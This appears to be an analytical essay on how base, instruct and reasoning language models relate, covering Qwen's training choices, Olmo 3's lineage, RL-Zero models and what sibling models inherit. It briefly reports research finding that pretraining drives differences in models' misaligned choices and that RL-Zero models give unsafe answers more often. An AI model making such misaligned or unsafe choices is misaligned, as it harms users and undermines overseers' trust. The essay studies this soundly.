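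The comparison uses several dimensions of style, such as how much a text reads like a story. For each dimension $d$, the score is

$$b_d = \frac{\text{average of }\big(v_d^{\text{author}} - v_d^{\text{model}}\big)}{\text{SE}_d}$$

where $v_d$ is a continuation's position on that dimension and $\text{SE}_d$ is the standard error of the difference between the two parts of the original texts. Dividing by it allows for the fact that authors change style within a text too. The overall score is the length of the vector of these values, $\sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$, and a lower score means a closer match. An excellent summary of a short story would do badly on this test, although many people who paste a story into a chatbot want exactly that.

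The model davinci-002 was one of those that Milička and colleagues valued most, because it had no reinforcement learning and its training data probably included little output from other models. OpenAI scheduled it and one other base model for shutdown.

Developers who publish their models' weights still release many base models, mainly as material for further training. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released a 35-billion-parameter base model in its Qwen3.5 family, which it recommends for fine-tuning and research, "not direct interaction". Even so, the team had already trained the model on the markers that open and close a chat turn, so others can turn it into an assistant with less training.

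A single company may release base versions of some models and not others. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen3 32B has no released base model. AI2 published Olmo 3's base models with their training data and many intermediate checkpoints. A base model can therefore still be a product, but its makers now mostly expect customers to do the later stages of training themselves.

### Qwen's split and reunion

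The case for separating instruct models from reasoning models looked strong in 2025. In April, the Qwen team released Qwen3, which let users switch written reasoning on or off. In July, the team dropped this design and announced that it would train Instruct and Thinking models separately "so we can get the best quality possible" (quoted in Nebius, 2025).

Junyang Lin, in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, explains the decision from experience on the Qwen team. Qwen3 was first taught to reason, and a later training stage merged in quick answers. The data was the hard part, because a good instruct model is rewarded for short, direct answers in the right format, often on repetitive business tasks such as labeling or rewriting, while a good thinking model is rewarded for spending more tokens on hard problems and trying several approaches. Unless developers choose the combined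 data carefully, Lin writes, the result is usually "mediocre in both directions". Many customers also wanted cheap, fast answers in bulk and had little use for a reasoning mode.

The July Instruct model scored higher than the original Qwen3 with reasoning switched off on 27 of the 28 tests Qwen reports for both. Its score rose from 24.7 to 70.3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and from 52.0 to 79.2 on the Arena-Hard chat test. But it also rose from 12.2 to 54.3 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Dropping a reasoning mode can't plausibly teach a model that many facts, so other changes to the training must explain a good part of the improvement. The comparison therefore doesn't show that separating the modes made the model better.

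In February 2026 the team reversed course again. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) describes a new flagship model with both modes in one set of weights. Anthropic had taken the combined approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and DeepSeek moved to it with V3.1. The conflict Lin describes was evidently real, but these releases suggest that developers can manage it within one model.

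Combining two modes doesn't necessarily make them one product, though. Lin argues that a successful merger needs a smooth range of effort, ideally with the model choosing how long to think. Without that, a single checkpoint may behave like two awkwardly joined personalities. So the number of checkpoints a company releases is a poor guide to how many products it has made.

### Different standards, or just different prices?

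Models' behavior supports the separate-products view better than their release histories do. Ge and colleagues compared how leading models from several companies made risky choices and found two clusters. One contained three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the other contained four chat models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Correlations were above 0.8 within each cluster and typically about 0.6 or lower between them, so on the few gambles tested, a model usually behaved more like competitors' models of the same type than like its own company's model of the other type. The chat models were also much more likely to change their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

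Models that behave differently can still be judged by the same standards, however. Olmo 3 is a good test because AI2 ran many of the same benchmarks on the finished 32-billion-parameter Think and Instruct models. Think scored higher on all 16 shared tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat. Those results alone give no reason to choose Instruct over Think.

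Instruct's advantages are that it has a better safety score and answers without reasoning at length first. Ettinger and colleagues intended it for everyday requests, such as advice and looking things up, where waiting for the model to think may not be worthwhile. They also chose among versions differently. When average scores tied, they gave more weight to tests on which longer answers don't help, and they tried out the models by hand to catch problems the tests had missed.

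Suppose a company has a million support tickets to label. A thinking model labels 97% correctly and uses 2,000 tokens per ticket, while an instruct model labels 95% correctly and uses 100. The thinking model labels 20,000 more tickets correctly, but it uses 95,000 extra tokens for each additional correct label. The company would probably choose the instruct model, but a hospital checking drug doses might accept using far more extra tokens than that to avoid one error.

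A defender of the cumulative view can reply that the company and the hospital both want a correct answer and differ only in how much they will spend to get it. This is a good reply for Think and Instruct, apart from their difference in safety. It works less well for base models, because a user who wants the next page of a story and a user who wants a summary disagree about what counts as a good response, however much they would spend. The second premise is therefore more convincing when it separates base models from assistants than when it separates one assistant from another.

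### Olmo 3's family tree

Olmo 3 has a published pedigree, which shows what branching looks like in practice. For the 7-billion-parameter models, it is:

- Base model
  - SFT on examples with written reasoning
    - DPO, then reinforcement learning: **Think**
    - A second round of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning: **Instruct**
  - Reinforcement learning with no SFT or DPO: **five RL-Zero models**

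Surprisingly, AI2 trained Instruct from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Instruction following usually comes first and reasoning last, but here the model learned to reason at length before it learned to answer briefly. This "warm start", as AI2 calls it, raised Instruct's average score after SFT by 3.3 points. Oddly, scores on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard rose by only 0.1.

For the second round of SFT, AI2 removed the written reasoning from examples that had originally contained it. The resulting model no longer used the thinking format, and its answers were about as short as those of a model that had skipped the first round. Training on these examples seems to have stopped the model from writing out its reasoning while preserving some of the underlying skill. A developer would hope for this from a cumulative process, even though the model had to lose the most visible result of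 the earlier stage.

Neither the finished Think model nor Instruct was built from the other, so the stages don't form a single sequence. The models aren't unrelated products either, because training on long reasoning affected Instruct even though AI2 designed it not to show any.

Some branches are also merged back into one model instead of becoming products. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe how 2026 recipes increasingly train specialist models and then combine them. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, learned from more than ten specialist teachers in two rounds. Lambert and Timbers give three reasons. First, training on many subjects in one reinforcement learning run is expensive, and the subjects eventually interfere with one another. Second, specialists are cheap to make, and separate teams can work on them at the same time. Third, on-policy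 distillation has matured. Since these branches are steps in making a single assistant, branching alone is weak evidence for the separate-products view.

### Can a developer skip SFT?

The RL-Zero models, which AI2 made for research, test the third premise more directly because they had no SFT. Most earlier experiments of this kind used base models with undisclosed training data, so reinforcement learning might only have brought out memorized test answers. AI2 removed problems that overlapped with its pretraining and midtraining data. It also ran a control in which it rewarded answers at random, and this produced no improvement.

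Training with real rewards on about 13,300 mathematics problems raised scores on the AIME contests sharply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. It also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that training pushed the model beyond its initial capabilities. That may be right, but the chance would also rise if the model only became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. For example, raising a success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten would lift the chance of a correct answer in 32 attempts from 3% to 97%.

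A model can learn to reason much better without SFT, but that doesn't mean it can do so without examples. Olmo 3's base model had already seen instructions and written-out reasoning in midtraining, which taught it some of what SFT usually teaches. AI2 compared two early base models with different midtraining data. In the one with too little reasoning data, answers didn't grow longer during reinforcement learning, and the model didn't learn to backtrack or check its work.

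The RL-Zero models also had several shortcomings as assistants. AI2 got far better results with simple prompts than with the standard templates for post-trained models, because midtraining had left out most special formatting. It also had to remove this formatting from the test questions. The version trained on a mixture of tasks improved on all of them, but less on each than the specialized versions did. In Latif and colleagues' safety tests, all five RL-Zero models gave unsafe answers more often than Instruct did after SFT.

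DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known model of this kind, has a similar history. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without SFT, and got strong reasoning, but acknowledged in its report on R1 that the answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Lambert and Timbers describe R1-Zero as a way to seed reasoning behavior for the full R1 training run, "not a separate product". For R1, the model it meant people to talk to, DeepSeek used SFT twice. Training began with SFT on a small set of examples, continued with reinforcement learning on reasoning, returned to SFT on selected answers from the model, and ended with more reinforcement learning.

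These cases support the premise that stages are optional, but only for some purposes. A researcher studying reinforcement learning can skip SFT, but nobody has shown with these models that a developer can skip it and still get a safe, readable general assistant. Better rewards might one day make that possible.

### What sibling models inherit

The best defense of the cumulative view is that models with different purposes can still get much of their quality from the same earlier training. Olmo 3's Instruct model inherited a gain from the Think branch, and it could inherit faults the same way. If the SFT examples for Think taught a bad habit, both Think and Instruct could inherit it, but the RL-Zero models could not get it from that source. A fault in the base model could reach all of them, and repairing it in Instruct's preference data would not fix it in Think.

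This inheritance can be large. Tice and colleagues gave models with different pretraining the same SFT and DPO, and the models still differed widely in their misaligned choices. Pretraining was the main cause of the difference, which a customer would miss by treating each chat model as a product of its chat training alone.

A model can also build on an earlier one through its training data. ChatGPT's training data included InstructGPT's, so work on the instruct model contributed to the chat model whether or not the two shared a checkpoint. In the 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe, on-policy distillation transfers skills from specialist models to a final model, which need not contain the specialists' weights.

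None of this refutes the separate-products argument's claim that the models can't be ranked on a single scale. Ancestry helps explain what a model can do and where its faults came from, but it doesn't determine which model a user should prefer. A researcher who wants to match an author's style may still be right to choose davinci-002 over every later assistant. But shared ancestry does weaken the second half of the argument's conclusion, because developers can improve several products at once by improving a stage those products share. AI2 did this when it used one round of SFT for both a model that reasons at length and a model that answers immediately.
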